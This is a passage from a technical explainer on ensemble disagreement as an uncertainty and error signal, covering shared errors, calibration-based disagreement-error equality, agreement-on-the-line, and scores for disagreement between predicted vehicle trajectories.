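Disagreement tracks error well across the first two inputs, but the next two have the largest errors and the same disagreement as the familiar road. Scene C could resemble either of these last two. The members may all have failed to learn the signs that a parked car is about to leave, or there may have been no signs. One outcome isn't enough to tell b from e.

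With five members, disagreement captures 80% of v, and the other 20% remains in the ensemble's error. With fifty members, the shares are 98% and 2%. A larger ensemble therefore measures v more precisely while removing more of it from the error, until almost all of the remaining error is b² + s. Disagreement can then track the ensemble's error across inputs only if v happens to rise with b² or s. A single member's expected squared error is b² + v + s, so disagreement should be a better guide to one member's errors than to those of the ensemble average.

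On rare inputs, v and b plausibly rise together. Where training examples are plentiful, the networks learn much the same answer, usually a good one. Where examples are scarce, the random starting weights have more influence, so the networks disagree, and the same scarcity can make them wrong in the same direction. Krogh and Vedelsby note that networks that all fit a training example closely have low error and low disagreement there. An input with high disagreement therefore cannot lie right next to such an example.

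McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, tested this in climate simulations. They trained ensembles of 100 networks to predict the phase of El Niño, the recurring warming and cooling of the tropical Pacific, up to 24 months ahead. Within each ensemble, the networks differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. More training data reduced disagreement. On test data from the simulated years 1850 to 1949, disagreement was highest in the ensemble trained on those years, lower in the one trained on data up to 2024, and lowest in the one trained on data up to 2098.

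When McAfee and Barnes tested the ensembles on the simulated future, disagreement and the members' average loss both rose from about 2040. This supports using disagreement to detect harmful changes in conditions, though it showed less exactly how harmful the change was. Loss grew proportionally more for predictions five to ten months ahead than for shorter ones, but disagreement grew more for the shorter ones. Performance also fell most for predictions that started from La Niña, the cool phase, while disagreement rose by similar amounts from every phase. McAfee and Barnes conclude that disagreement predicts how much an ensemble gains from averaging, not the error itself.

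### Errors that all members make

The simplest reason the members agree on a wrong prediction is that the outcome depends on chance, as at the junction in the table above. More training only makes them agree more closely.

A missing input has much the same effect. Suppose a data set doesn't record indicator lights. A person watching the road could see which way a car will turn, but the turn appears random from the inputs the members receive. A change in the relation between inputs and outcomes is a more serious problem. In another city, drivers in the same position at the same speed may turn left more often. The inputs are still familiar, so the members agree as before, even though their predictions are worse. McAfee and Barnes note that disagreement cannot detect a shift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

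Wrong labels can also create shared error. If a tracking system always places cyclists a metre too close to the kerb, all members will learn to predict them there. A test on tracks from the same system wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the test labels contain it too. Occasional random tracking errors, by contrast, act more like noise in the training data, and members may partly average them out.

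The effect of a gap in the training data is harder to predict. Members trained without snow may extrapolate differently on a snowy road, which raises v, or they may all make the predictions they would make for a dry road, which raises only b.

An architecture or training method can prevent all ensemble members from fitting the data. *Position* (Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman, 2025) shows this with a Deep Ensemble that learns an artificial curve, which oscillates rapidly with almost no noise in the data on the left and is smooth with noisy data on the right. Regularisation, which reduces overfitting by favouring simpler functions, made the networks miss the true curve on the left in much the same way. Their disagreement was therefore low where their average prediction was systematically wrong.

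Each network's predicted variance was too high in the same region because training had fitted it to the squared errors, which included the shared error as well as the small amount of noise. Model uncertainty was therefore counted as ambiguity in the data. Jiménez and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in current methods of separating the two. It does mean total uncertainty can reveal some shared errors that disagreement misses, but only those that also occur on the training data. Neither measure would detect wrong labels or changes after training.

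Good training can even increase agreement on wrong answers. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) applies the ambiguity decomposition to two models and their midpoint, the average of their predictions. Suppose both models have a mean squared error of 100 and no model of their type can do better than 99. If the midpoint is also a model of this type, its error is at least 99, so the average disagreement can be at most 1. The two models must nearly agree because both are close to the best their type can do, even if their errors are large.

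### How much error language models share

Measuring b in the formulas above requires true answers and several models that predict the same quantities. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) measured b for language models that simulate survey respondents. Zerhoudi had six models from four families answer 60 opinion questions as if they were people from each of 12 countries, then compared their answers with real survey results.

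All six simulators shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared variance was also the same in every country. If the simulators overstated support for some policy in Germany, they often overstated it by a similar amount in Kenya.

Subtracting one country's estimate from another's removes any error common to both countries. This makes it possible to test whether disagreement works better once some of the error shared by the simulators is gone. Suppose 40% of Germans and 30% of Kenyans support a policy, and every simulator estimates 60% and 50%. The simulators agree perfectly even though each estimate is 20 percentage points too high, so disagreement doesn't reveal the error. But the difference between the countries is 10 points in both the surveys and the simulations. Errors that differ between countries remain after the subtraction, whether or not the simulators share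 them.

Zerhoudi called an estimate invalid if it was clearly more than 10 percentage points off, and valid if it was clearly within that margin. Disagreement separated invalid from valid estimates with an AUROC of 0.87 for differences between countries, which the paper calls contrasts, but only 0.71 for levels, the share of people in one country who chose an answer.

A second test removed the shared error. For each answer to each question, Zerhoudi estimated the simulators' average error in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for the other five. The average error in those five countries fell from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points, a drop of about a third. Every disagreement score stayed the same, because subtracting the same number from every simulator's prediction does not change how far apart the predictions are. When Zerhoudi shuffled the corrections between questions,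 the error rose instead, which suggests that the real corrections captured something specific to each question.

The AUROC of 0.87 has several limitations. The variation in repeated answers, pooled over all six simulators, did equally well (0.88), so the result doesn't depend on comparing the simulators' average answers. The AUROC also excludes the 48% of contrasts that were too uncertain to call valid or invalid. Among contrasts with a clear verdict, setting aside the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement only lowered the invalid share from 63.7% to 54.8%. The AUROC was close to chance for two other quantities, average answers on a scale (0.51) and complete distributions of answers (0.47). For the distributions, the simulators shared 94% of the error variance, which left little for disagreement to detect.

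The percentages are for opinion surveys and may be very different for trajectory prediction, but the distinction between levels and contrasts still applies. A predicted position is a level, so a shared error in it does not cancel out as it would in a contrast.

### Different models and repeated answers

Models can disagree on a question even when one of them makes the same error every time. If a language model gives the same wrong answer ten times, comparing those answers doesn't reveal the mistake, but a model from another company may answer differently. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, using five models of similar size from different companies and ten tasks, including question answering, translation and school mathematics.

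For each question, they measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning when it answered repeatedly. They also measured cross-model disagreement, which is how much less similar the model's answers were to the other models' answers than to one another. Another language model judged which answers were correct.

When a model's repeated answers agreed closely, cross-model disagreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, even in the 5% of cases with the closest agreement. The difference shrank as the model's own answers became more varied. So cross-model disagreement was most useful for detecting confident mistakes, which repeated answers from one model cannot reveal.

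Drawing more answers from the same model didn't make up for leaving out the other models. On trivia questions, twenty answers from Mistral-7B gave an AUROC of 0.76 for detecting its mistakes. One answer from each of the five models, scored by the sum of the two measures, gave 0.87.

Cross-model disagreement alone was often a weak uncertainty signal. Its average AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.54 on five of the ten tasks, hardly better than chance, though it reached 0.77 on questions about a conversation. It was much more useful when added to the variation in a model's own answers. On questions that require facts from several documents, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for a model's own variation alone.

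Hamidieh and colleagues found that cross-model disagreement worked best when the models tended to get the same questions right. When a question has one correct answer, models that get it right agree, while models that get it wrong often make different mistakes. A news article can have several good but very different summaries, so disagreement between models need not mean that any of them is wrong. The same problem arises when models predict paths at junctions, where several different paths can be plausible.

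### What makes members independent

Whether an error counts as shared depends on what differs between the members. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) points out that the usual split of error into bias and variance can describe variation over training sets, random starting weights or a fixed collection of models. A mistake caused by one unlucky training set is variance if each member has its own training set, but shared error if all members use that set.

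The deviations may also be partly related instead of fully independent. If every pair has correlation ρ, the formulas in *AgenticRS-EnsNAS* (2026) change the two terms to

contribution to the ensemble's error = (v/M) · [1 + (M − 1)ρ]

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/M)(1 − ρ) v

*DICE* (2021) gives an equivalent formula for the error and credits it to Ueda and Nakano (1996). Disagreement and error always add up to v, so a higher correlation lowers disagreement and raises the error by the same amount. For five members with v = 1, disagreement is 0.80 and the error is 0.20 without correlation. At a correlation of 0.6 they are 0.32 and 0.68, and at 0.9 they are 0.08 and 0.92.

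Networks trained from different random seeds reach different solutions, as Fort and colleagues showed, but they all learn from the same examples. Jiménez and colleagues call the variation between these solutions procedural and distinguish it from the variation that a new training set would cause. They argue that many methods capture only one of the two. Suppose half of all cars turn left at a junction, but by chance 15 of the 20 cars in the training data did. Five networks with different seeds may then agree on a probability near 75% because they learned from the same small sample.

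If each member learned from its own sample of 20 cars, their predictions would vary about as much as such samples do, and their disagreement would show how much uncertainty comes from having so little data. Bootstrapping imitates this by drawing repeatedly from one pool, but if the pool has no snow, or a label is wrong throughout, every sample has the same flaw. Bootstrapping also reduced accuracy in tests by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues. Krogh and Vedelsby saw a similar trade-off when they withheld a different 40 of 200 examples from each of five networks. The average prediction was about as accurate as when every network used all 200, and other set-ups gave better or worse results. Recordings from different cities or sensors would make members more independent, but they are much more expensive to collect.

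Krogh and Vedelsby suggested combining networks with different architectures, or even completely different types of model. If one design tends to predict too high a speed and another too low, their predictions will disagree, whereas five copies of either design would agree despite the error. Hamidieh and colleagues found some support for this in language models. Adding random noise to one model's weights sometimes improved error detection, but generally by less than using models from different companies. Those models also differ in training data and methods, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Some driving ensembles also mix architectures, and a later section covers their results.

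Comparing a model with weaker ones can make the signal worse. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B was right 69% of the time, more often than any of the other four models. Using its disagreement with them to detect its mistakes gave an AUROC of only 0.35, well below chance, presumably because the other models were often the ones that were wrong. The variation in Llama's own answers gave an AUROC of 0.73 by itself, but adding the disagreement lowered it to 0.63.

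Even models from separate teams can make much the same errors. In *Not All Accuracy Is Equal*, Dudley and Eisenberg (2026) compared models that research groups submitted to the COVID-19 Forecast Hub of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Errors had an average correlation of about 0.60 between pairs of models, and 0.82 within three groups of similar models. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute this to shared surveillance data and the small number of methods in use. Some of the correlation must also come from chance, because an unexpected wave of infections makes every forecast too low. In either case, disagreement between the models would not reveal the error.

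Dudley and Eisenberg cite an evaluation in which an ensemble of 28 models had 66% of the error of a simple baseline, while the best single model had 67%. They calculate that 28 unbiased and independent models, each only 5% better than the baseline, could have reduced the error by 97%. This is too optimistic, because they divide the typical error by 28. Averaging divides the variance by 28, but it divides the typical error only by the square root of 28, or about 5.3. The reduction would then be roughly 82%, still far more than the 34% the real ensemble achieved.

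## When the rate of disagreement equals the rate of error in classification

Two classifiers can make the same mistake, so disagreement is an unreliable guide to whether either is right about a single input. Over a whole test set, however, the share of images on which they disagree can be close to the share that each one gets wrong. An engineer could then estimate a classifier's error rate without new labels by training it a second time and comparing the two sets of answers.

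### Two runs on the same training data

If two classifiers are each wrong on 10% of images, they can disagree on anywhere from 0% of images, if they make exactly the same mistakes, to 20%, if they are never wrong on the same image. Nakkiran and Bansal reported in 2020 that when each network learned from its own training set, the disagreement rate was close to the error rate, which would be 10% in this example. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that the two rates stay close even when both networks learn from the same images and differ only in their random seeds.

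The version in which the networks share a training set is more useful, because a second training set needs as many new labels as the first, and anyone who had those labels could use them to measure the error directly. It is also more surprising, since one would expect networks trained on the same data to make much the same mistakes.

Jiang and colleagues mainly trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and photographs of house numbers. They varied the network's width, learning rate, batch size and other settings, and trained two networks for each combination until they fitted the training images almost perfectly. The next table shows results for CIFAR-10 networks trained on 10,000 images. Its last column is explained below.

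| What differed between the runs | Test error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the images only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

When the networks were trained on the same images, disagreement slightly underestimated the test error. Across settings, the error was typically 1 to 1.3 times the disagreement, so 10% disagreement would suggest an error between 10% and 13%. Disagreement also tracked the differences in error between settings, with an R² (the share of variation that a straight line explains) generally above 0.85. Some of this correlation came from the large contrast between networks trained with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the images. Within either group, R² was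 around 0.7. Disagreement also matched error less closely for simple networks trained on all of MNIST, but the match returned when they had only 2,000 training images.

### Why calibrated votes make the two rates equal

Jiang and colleagues explain the match by calibration. Suppose we train the same network many times with different seeds and let each trained network vote on every image. If 80% of the networks label an image as a cat, its vote share for cat is 0.8. The votes are calibrated if 80% of all images with this vote share show cats.

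Suppose that 80% of the networks vote for cat and 20% for dog on a set of images, and that 80% of these images show cats and 20% show dogs. Two networks disagree if the first votes for cat and the second for dog, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, or the other way round, which adds another 0.16, for a total of 0.32. A single network is wrong if it votes for dog on a picture of a cat (0.16) or for cat on a picture of a dog (0.16), so its error rate is also 0.32. The two rates are equal because the true labels are split in the same way as the votes, so comparing a network with the truth gives the same result on average as comparing it with another network.

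Now suppose the minority is always right, so all of these images show dogs. Disagreement is still 0.32 because the votes haven't changed, but a single network is wrong with probability 0.80. If all the images show cats, that probability is 0.20.

The equality applies to a typical single network. In the calibrated case, a majority vote would label all of these images "cat" and be wrong on 20% of them, compared with 32% for one network.

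The proof for any number of classes requires only a weaker condition, which Jiang and colleagues call class-aggregated calibration. It holds if, for every vote share q, the class is the true one in a fraction q of all image-class pairs in which the class received that share. The same image can appear in several pairs if several classes received the same share. Too many true labels among the cat pairs can offset too few among the dog pairs, which the stricter class-wise calibration does not allow.

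Let n(q) be the average number of such combinations per image.

1. For a given combination, one network votes for the class with probability q, and a second network votes for some other class with probability 1 − q. All combinations with vote share q therefore add n(q) · q(1 − q) to the rate of disagreement.
2. For the error, a combination counts only if its class is the true one. Calibration makes this so in a fraction q of cases, and a network then misses the true class with probability 1 − q. These combinations therefore add n(q) · q(1 − q) to the error rate as well.
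3. Adding up the contributions of all vote shares gives

disagreement rate = Σ n(q) · q(1 − q) = error rate

Only the second step uses calibration. If the votes are imperfectly calibrated, the fraction of cases in which the class is correct differs from q. The calibration error in the table is the difference between this fraction and q, weighted by n(q) and summed over all vote shares. Jiang and colleagues prove that the gap between disagreement and error is at most this sum. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, the bound was three to four times the actual gap.

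The theorem concerns the average over many pairs of networks, so it doesn't explain why one pair is usually enough. An ensemble of two networks is poorly calibrated, with a calibration error above 0.42, because its vote shares can only be 0, ½ or 1. Yet the disagreement varied little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Jiang and colleagues offer only a preliminary explanation for this.

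### New kinds of images and the objection of Kirsch and Gal

The proof doesn't require the test images to resemble the training images, as long as the votes are calibrated on the test images. Jiang and colleagues tested this on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained pairs of networks on one style and tested them on all four. These are some of the results for networks pretrained on ImageNet.

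| Trained on | Tested on | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6% | 13.3% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Photographs | Paintings | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0% | 29.1% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |

The first two matches are very close. But disagreement was about 25% both from cartoons to paintings and from photographs to sketches, while the error was almost three times as high in the second case. Someone with only unlabelled images could not have detected this difference in error. Disagreement was also lower than the error in eleven of the twelve combinations with different styles, so using it to estimate the error would usually have made the networks look more accurate than they were.

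Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the reasoning is circular. To know whether disagreement equals the error on new images, an engineer must check that the votes are calibrated on those images. This takes labels, and with labels she could measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection. Jiang and colleagues answer that one can probably assume calibration when the test data resemble the training data. That may be right, but labelled examples are also most likely to exist already in that situation.

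Kirsch and Gal also tested the assumption. They trained 25 large networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on its own test images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They started with the images on which the networks disagreed least, then gradually added the rest. The calibration error rose on both test sets and was higher on CINIC-10. It also rose with disagreement for an ensemble of ImageNet classifiers and for networks trained on the photographs in PACS and tested on its other styles. The theoretical guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high. For the networks in the table above that were trained on photographs and tested on cartoons, the calibration error was 1.07, so the guarantee puts no useful limit on the gap between the disagreement and error rates, which can never exceed 1.

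The same experiments also give the method some support. As Kirsch and Gal included images with more disagreement, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, and the error rose almost linearly with disagreement. They accept that this is an intriguing property of ensembles but argue that the calibration error doesn't explain it. Their objection therefore counts strongly against treating the theorem as a guarantee on new data, but less against the match observed on familiar data.

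Kirsch and Gal's simpler proof also shows that the rate of disagreement is the error rate the ensemble would have if its vote shares were the true probabilities. The same equality holds for two random draws from the output probabilities of a single calibrated network, so the theorem doesn't depend on separate training. Kirsch and Gal conclude that the rate of disagreement reflects total uncertainty and does not isolate model uncertainty. For example, networks that all give left and right turns about equal probability can still split their votes if each must output one turn.

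### Estimating accuracy from agreement between pairs

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses the agreement between networks without requiring it to equal their accuracy. It starts from an earlier observation that if one plots many networks' accuracy on shifted data against their accuracy on familiar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. An engineer could use the line to predict a network's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on the familiar data, but drawing it requires labels for both.

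Baek and colleagues found that pairs of networks often follow almost the same line when one plots how frequently they agree on each data set. This line needs no labels. With Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which makes the points lie closer to a straight line, the two relations are

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + b

Φ⁻¹(agreement on shifted data) = a · Φ⁻¹(agreement on familiar data) + b

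Suppose one pair of networks agrees on 84% of familiar images and 69% of shifted ones, and another pair agrees on 93% and 84%. These two points give a slope a of about 1.04 and an intercept b of about −0.53. A network that is right on 90% of familiar images should then be right on about 79% of shifted ones. Real estimates use more pairs and require at least three networks.

The method doesn't need calibrated votes, but it still needs labelled familiar data to measure the 90%, and it assumes that the two lines coincide. An engineer can partly check this assumption, because the agreement points usually scatter when the accuracy points do. This happens on Camelyon17, a set of medical images from different laboratories, where she could see from the scatter that she shouldn't use the estimate. But if the agreement points form a neat line with the wrong slope, she would have no such sign that the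 estimate is unreliable.

Researchers first observed the regularity in deep networks. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (2025) proves that it can also arise in linear classifiers when each class's inputs are normally distributed.

### Tests with pretrained models

Many engineers now start from a large pretrained model and fine-tune it, which means training it briefly for their task. The resulting models share most of what they have learned, so they may make the same mistakes on new data. Saxena, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line*, tested whether agreement is still useful for these models.

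They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model that differed in only one respect, either the random starting weights of the last layer, the order of the training data, or the 10% of the data that each copy received. The image model was CLIP, with all but its last layer frozen. The language models in the following results were two small ones, GPT2-Medium and OPT-125M. The numbers are average errors in the estimated performance, as a percentage of the true value.

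| Shifted data | Random last layer | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 images with artificial damage | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from another collection (SNLI) | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

The agreement line reliably matched the accuracy line only when the copies started with different random last layers. When the copies differed only in data order or subset, they agreed almost as often on shifted data as on familiar data, even though they were less accurate on the shifted data. In the image tests, the agreement points still formed a clear line, so the wrong slope could not be detected from the fit. The source of randomness mattered much less for networks trained from scratch.

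Saxena and colleagues also combined models with different pretraining. Language models pretrained on different text collections still followed a common line. This is less certain for image models, because earlier studies found that models pretrained on different image collections can be equally accurate on familiar data but differ in accuracy on shifted data.

These models are small or old, and newer ones may share more of their mistakes. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), two models from 2026 agreed with each other about three times as strongly as two from 2024, and far more than models agreed with human readers. But agreement with readers rose at a similar rate, and the comparison did not measure accuracy. The result is a reason to repeat the tests on newer models, but it doesn't show that the method now fails.

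### From labels to distances

Two classifiers either give the same label or they don't, and each label is either right or wrong. Two predicted paths almost never match each other or the true path exactly, so by this standard disagreement and error would both be nearly 100%. An engineer could instead set a threshold of two metres, and count a predicted position as wrong if it is farther than that from the truth and two members as disagreeing if their predictions are farther than that apart. But both rates would then depend on the threshold, and they would be equal only if the true positions were spread around the predictions in the same way as the other members' predictions.

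In the formulas from the previous section, the expected squared error of one member is b² + v + s, and the expected squared distance between two members is 2v. These are equal only if v = b² + s, so individual deviations must contribute as much as the shared error and chance combined. At the invented junction where left and right are equally likely, the squared distance is 0.2 square metres and the squared error is 9.1. The equality could still hold for manoeuvre labels such as those Shao and colleagues used, but not for the distances in metres that most trajectory tests report.

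Even in classification, disagreement can give the correct error rate for the test set without showing which answers are wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal found that the error was higher than the disagreement on many images and lower on many others, and that the differences cancelled out. This ruled out the simple explanation that every image is either so easy that all networks get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, because disagreement would then equal the error on each image.

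Jiang and colleagues proved with an example that the two rates can match without calibration. On half of the images, 10% of the networks predict cat and the rest predict dog, while 25% of these images show cats. Two networks disagree on 18% of these images, and each is wrong on 30%. On the other half, 20% of the networks predict cat but none of the images show one, so the disagreement is 32% and the error 20%. Both rates are exactly 25% over the whole set, yet an engineer who checked the images with the most disagreement first would start with the half that has fewer errors.

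## How to measure disagreement between predicted trajectories

If each member of an ensemble predicts one number, the variance of those numbers is an obvious measure of disagreement. Trajectory models are harder to compare because most of them return several paths, each with a probability, in no fixed order. Suppose two members predict the same left turn and the same right turn, each with probability one half, but list them in opposite orders. Comparing the paths in the order listed gives large distances, even though the predictions are identical.

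Matching each path to the nearest path of the other member works in this example but not in general. One member may use three of its paths for left turns at different speeds while another uses only one, which leaves two paths without a match. Pooling all the endpoints and taking their variance avoids matching, but it measures total uncertainty. If the two turns end 20 metres to the left and 20 metres to the right, the pooled variance is 400 square metres even when all members agree perfectly.

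Distelzweig, Kosman and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Forecasting via Model-Based Risk Minimization*, met the same difficulty when they tried to combine the predictions of three different models. They first kept the five paths with the highest predicted probabilities out of 30 for each car. These five covered the possible futures poorly, and predictions got worse as the researchers added members to the ensemble. They attribute this to the lack of alignment between the models. Their method instead searches for the five paths with the lowest expected minADE, treating all 30 weighted paths as possible futures. This improves the prediction but doesn't measure how far the members disagree.

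Researchers have proposed several scores for measuring disagreement between predicted trajectories. They differ in which part of each ensemble member's output they use, and so in what they count as disagreement.

### Variance of the most probable endpoints

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, trained five recurrent networks that differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training examples. They take the most probable path from each network and keep only its final position (x_m, y_m). The score is the larger of the two variances:

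endpoint variance = max( Var(x₁, …, x₅), Var(y₁, …, y₅) )

The result is in square metres. If it exceeds a threshold chosen using the training data, the system stops using the network's prediction. A later section describes what the system does instead.

Using one path per member avoids having to match paths between members, but the score ignores every other path and all the probabilities. It also ignores everything before the endpoint. If one member predicts that a car will brake early for a pedestrian and another predicts that it will brake late, the score counts them as agreeing as long as the car ends up in the same place. The score also depends on the direction of the axes. Suppose the endpoints are spread along a straight road with a variance of 8 square metres. The score is 8 if the road runs along the x-axis, but 4 if it runs diagonally, because each coordinate then has a variance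 of 4.

Sun and colleagues tried several distance measures and found that this one worked best. They warn that the results were very sensitive to the choice of measure and encourage others to compare alternatives. They also gave every network the reference path that the car was following, including which exit it would take from a roundabout. This removed most of the uncertainty about direction, so their experiments hardly tested the score at junctions where a car could go more than one way.

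### Entropy of the predicted positions

Shao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Traffic Environment Quantitatively Affect the Autonomous Driving Prediction?*, use the whole path. Their five members are copies of GRIP++, a network that returns a single path for each road user, here with six positions over three seconds. For each moment t, they treat the five predicted positions as draws from a two-dimensional normal distribution and calculate its entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is. If σ_x and σ_y are the standard deviations of the five positions in the two directions, the entropy is

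H_t = ln 2π + 1 + ln(σ_x · σ_y)

The average predictive entropy (APE) is the mean of H_t over all moments, and the final predictive entropy (FPE) is its value at the last moment. H_t is 2.84 when the spread is one metre in both directions and −1.77 when it is 10 centimetres. The entropy of a continuous quantity can be negative, and this doesn't affect the ranking of scenes, which depends only on the order of the values.

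Because the formula multiplies the two spreads, the score can be low even when the members disagree widely in one direction, if they agree closely in the other. Suppose their predictions have a standard deviation of 4 metres along the lane, because they predict different speeds, but only 4 centimetres across it. The score is the same as if the standard deviation were 40 centimetres in both directions. If the members all predicted exactly the same position across the lane, the score would be minus infinity, however much their predicted speeds differed. Endpoint variance doesn't have this problem, since it takes the larger of the two variances.

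A GRIP++ network predicts a single path with no measure of ambiguity, so all of the spread between ensemble members is disagreement. But a single path cannot represent both a left and a right turn. If all five members predict a path straight ahead between the two roads, the junction gets a low disagreement score even though the car could turn either way.

In *Failure Detection for Motion Prediction of Autonomous Driving*, Shao and colleagues extended the network to predict a separate path for each of their four manoeuvres. The manoeuvre labels solve the matching problem, since one member's left turn can be compared with another's. The researchers measured disagreement by applying the entropy formula to the five members' paths for one manoeuvre, this time with the full covariance matrix to allow for a spread along a diagonal. To measure ambiguity, they averaged the members' paths for each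 manoeuvre and applied the same formula across the manoeuvres.

The tests of the disagreement measure used the paths for the manoeuvre that the road user actually made, so the score as tested is not fully label-free. A car in traffic would have to use the predicted manoeuvre, because the actual one has not happened yet.

Other predictors have no labelled manoeuvres. With Trajectron++, each ensemble member generated ten paths, and the researchers computed one score from the members' most probable paths and another from all 50 paths. The second score measures total uncertainty. At a junction, it represents the two narrow groups of paths as one broad normal distribution centred between the roads. If the roads were twice as far apart, the entropy of that distribution would rise by about 0.69, although the driver's choice would be no harder to predict.

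The predictor PGP samples many paths and groups them into clusters, so the spread of its final paths partly depends on the clustering. Shao and colleagues found that the entropy scores worked less well with PGP and concluded that a score has to suit the predictor. Clustering the paths of all five ensemble members together helped somewhat.

### Variance of the log-likelihood

Members don't need matching paths if they all rate the same one. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, use this idea in a method called Robust Imitative Planning. Each member is a network trained on expert driving that can calculate how likely an expert would be to drive any given path. It does so one position at a time. The next position s_t has a normal distribution whose mean and covariance depend on the scene and on the positions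 so far, and the likelihood of the path is the product over all steps:

q_m(path) = N(s₁; μ₁, Σ₁) · N(s₂; μ₂, Σ₂) · … · N(s_T; μ_T, Σ_T)

Each step has only one peak, but a small early movement to the left can shift all later peaks to the left, so the distribution over whole paths can still have several modes. The disagreement is the variance of the log-likelihood across members:

u(path) = Var_m [ ln q_m(path) ]

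This score takes both a scene and a path as input. Filos and colleagues use paths planned for the car itself, so the same scene has a different score for every plan. The score is not in metres, and it can be very large for paths to which every ensemble member assigns low probability.

Suppose three members predict a car's sideways position, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, and their means are −0.5, 0 and 0.5 metres. For a path at 0 metres, the variance of the log-likelihood is 0.06. For a path at 5 metres it is 67, over a thousand times as much, although the members' predictions have not changed. All three assign the second path a likelihood of practically zero and differ only in how small that likelihood is.

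The score can also be zero when the members disagree completely. If one member predicts the car at −20 metres and another predicts it at +20 metres with the same standard deviation, both give a path straight down the middle the same tiny likelihood. The average log-likelihood is worth checking alongside the variance because it would be very low here, showing that neither member predicted this path.

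### Mutual information

A fourth score compares the members' whole probability distributions. It is easiest to derive for a short list of possible futures c, such as left and right. Let p_m(c) be the probability that member m gives to future c, and p_E(c) the average over all M members. The entropy of a prediction p is

H(p) = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Applying this to the average prediction, and writing the first p_E as the average of the p_m, gives

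H(p_E) = −(1/M) Σ_m Σ_c p_m(c) ln p_E(c)

Since ln p_E(c) = ln p_m(c) − ln [p_m(c)/p_E(c)], the sum splits into two parts:

H(p_E) = (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m) + (1/M) Σ_m KL(p_m ‖ p_E)

The entropy of the combined prediction equals the members' average entropy plus their average Kullback–Leibler divergence from the combined prediction. Researchers usually interpret the first term as ambiguity and the second as model ignorance. The second term is the disagreement that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues defined in a footnote, divided by the number of members, M.

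This measure of disagreement is usually called mutual information. If we pick an ensemble member at random and draw a future from its prediction, mutual information measures how much that future reveals about which member it came from. If all members make the same prediction, it reveals nothing.

Shao and colleagues used this split for the four manoeuvres. On test scenes from a junction in Tianjin, the total entropy averaged 0.318, of which 0.250 was the members' own entropy and 0.068 was mutual information.

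When the members' probabilities differ only a little, mutual information is roughly proportional to the variance of those probabilities, a result that *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) credits to Smith and Gal (2018). Variance can therefore work well for trajectories if it is computed on the members' probabilities for each manoeuvre. Endpoint variance is a problem because it discards those probabilities and uses only positions.

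There are too many possible paths to list, so in *Stochasticity in Motion* Distelzweig and colleagues estimate the two entropies by sampling. They use an ensemble of three members and proceed as follows.

1. For each member, they fit a Gaussian mixture, which is a weighted sum of normal distributions, to the endpoints of its predicted paths. If a predictor already returns such a mixture, they use it directly.
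2. They draw the same number of random points from each mixture. Together, these points are a sample from the combined prediction.
3. For the total entropy, they calculate the average of the three members' densities at every point, take the negative logarithm, and average over all points.
4. For the ambiguity, they do the same with each member's own density at its own points, and then average over the members.
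5. They subtract the ambiguity from the total.

With N′ points y from each member and N = M · N′ points in all, the estimate is

mutual information ≈ −(1/N) Σ_n ln [ (1/M) Σ_m p_m(y_n) ] + (1/M) Σ_m (1/N′) Σ_n ln p_m(y_n^m)

Here y_n runs over all the points and y_n^m only over those from member m. The order of the paths no longer matters, because it doesn't affect the mixture.

The mutual information for an ensemble of M members is at most ln M, which is 1.10 for three members. The score approaches this limit once the three predictions hardly overlap, so members 5 metres apart can score nearly the same as members 50 metres apart. Mutual information is therefore unsuitable for stating the size of an error in metres.

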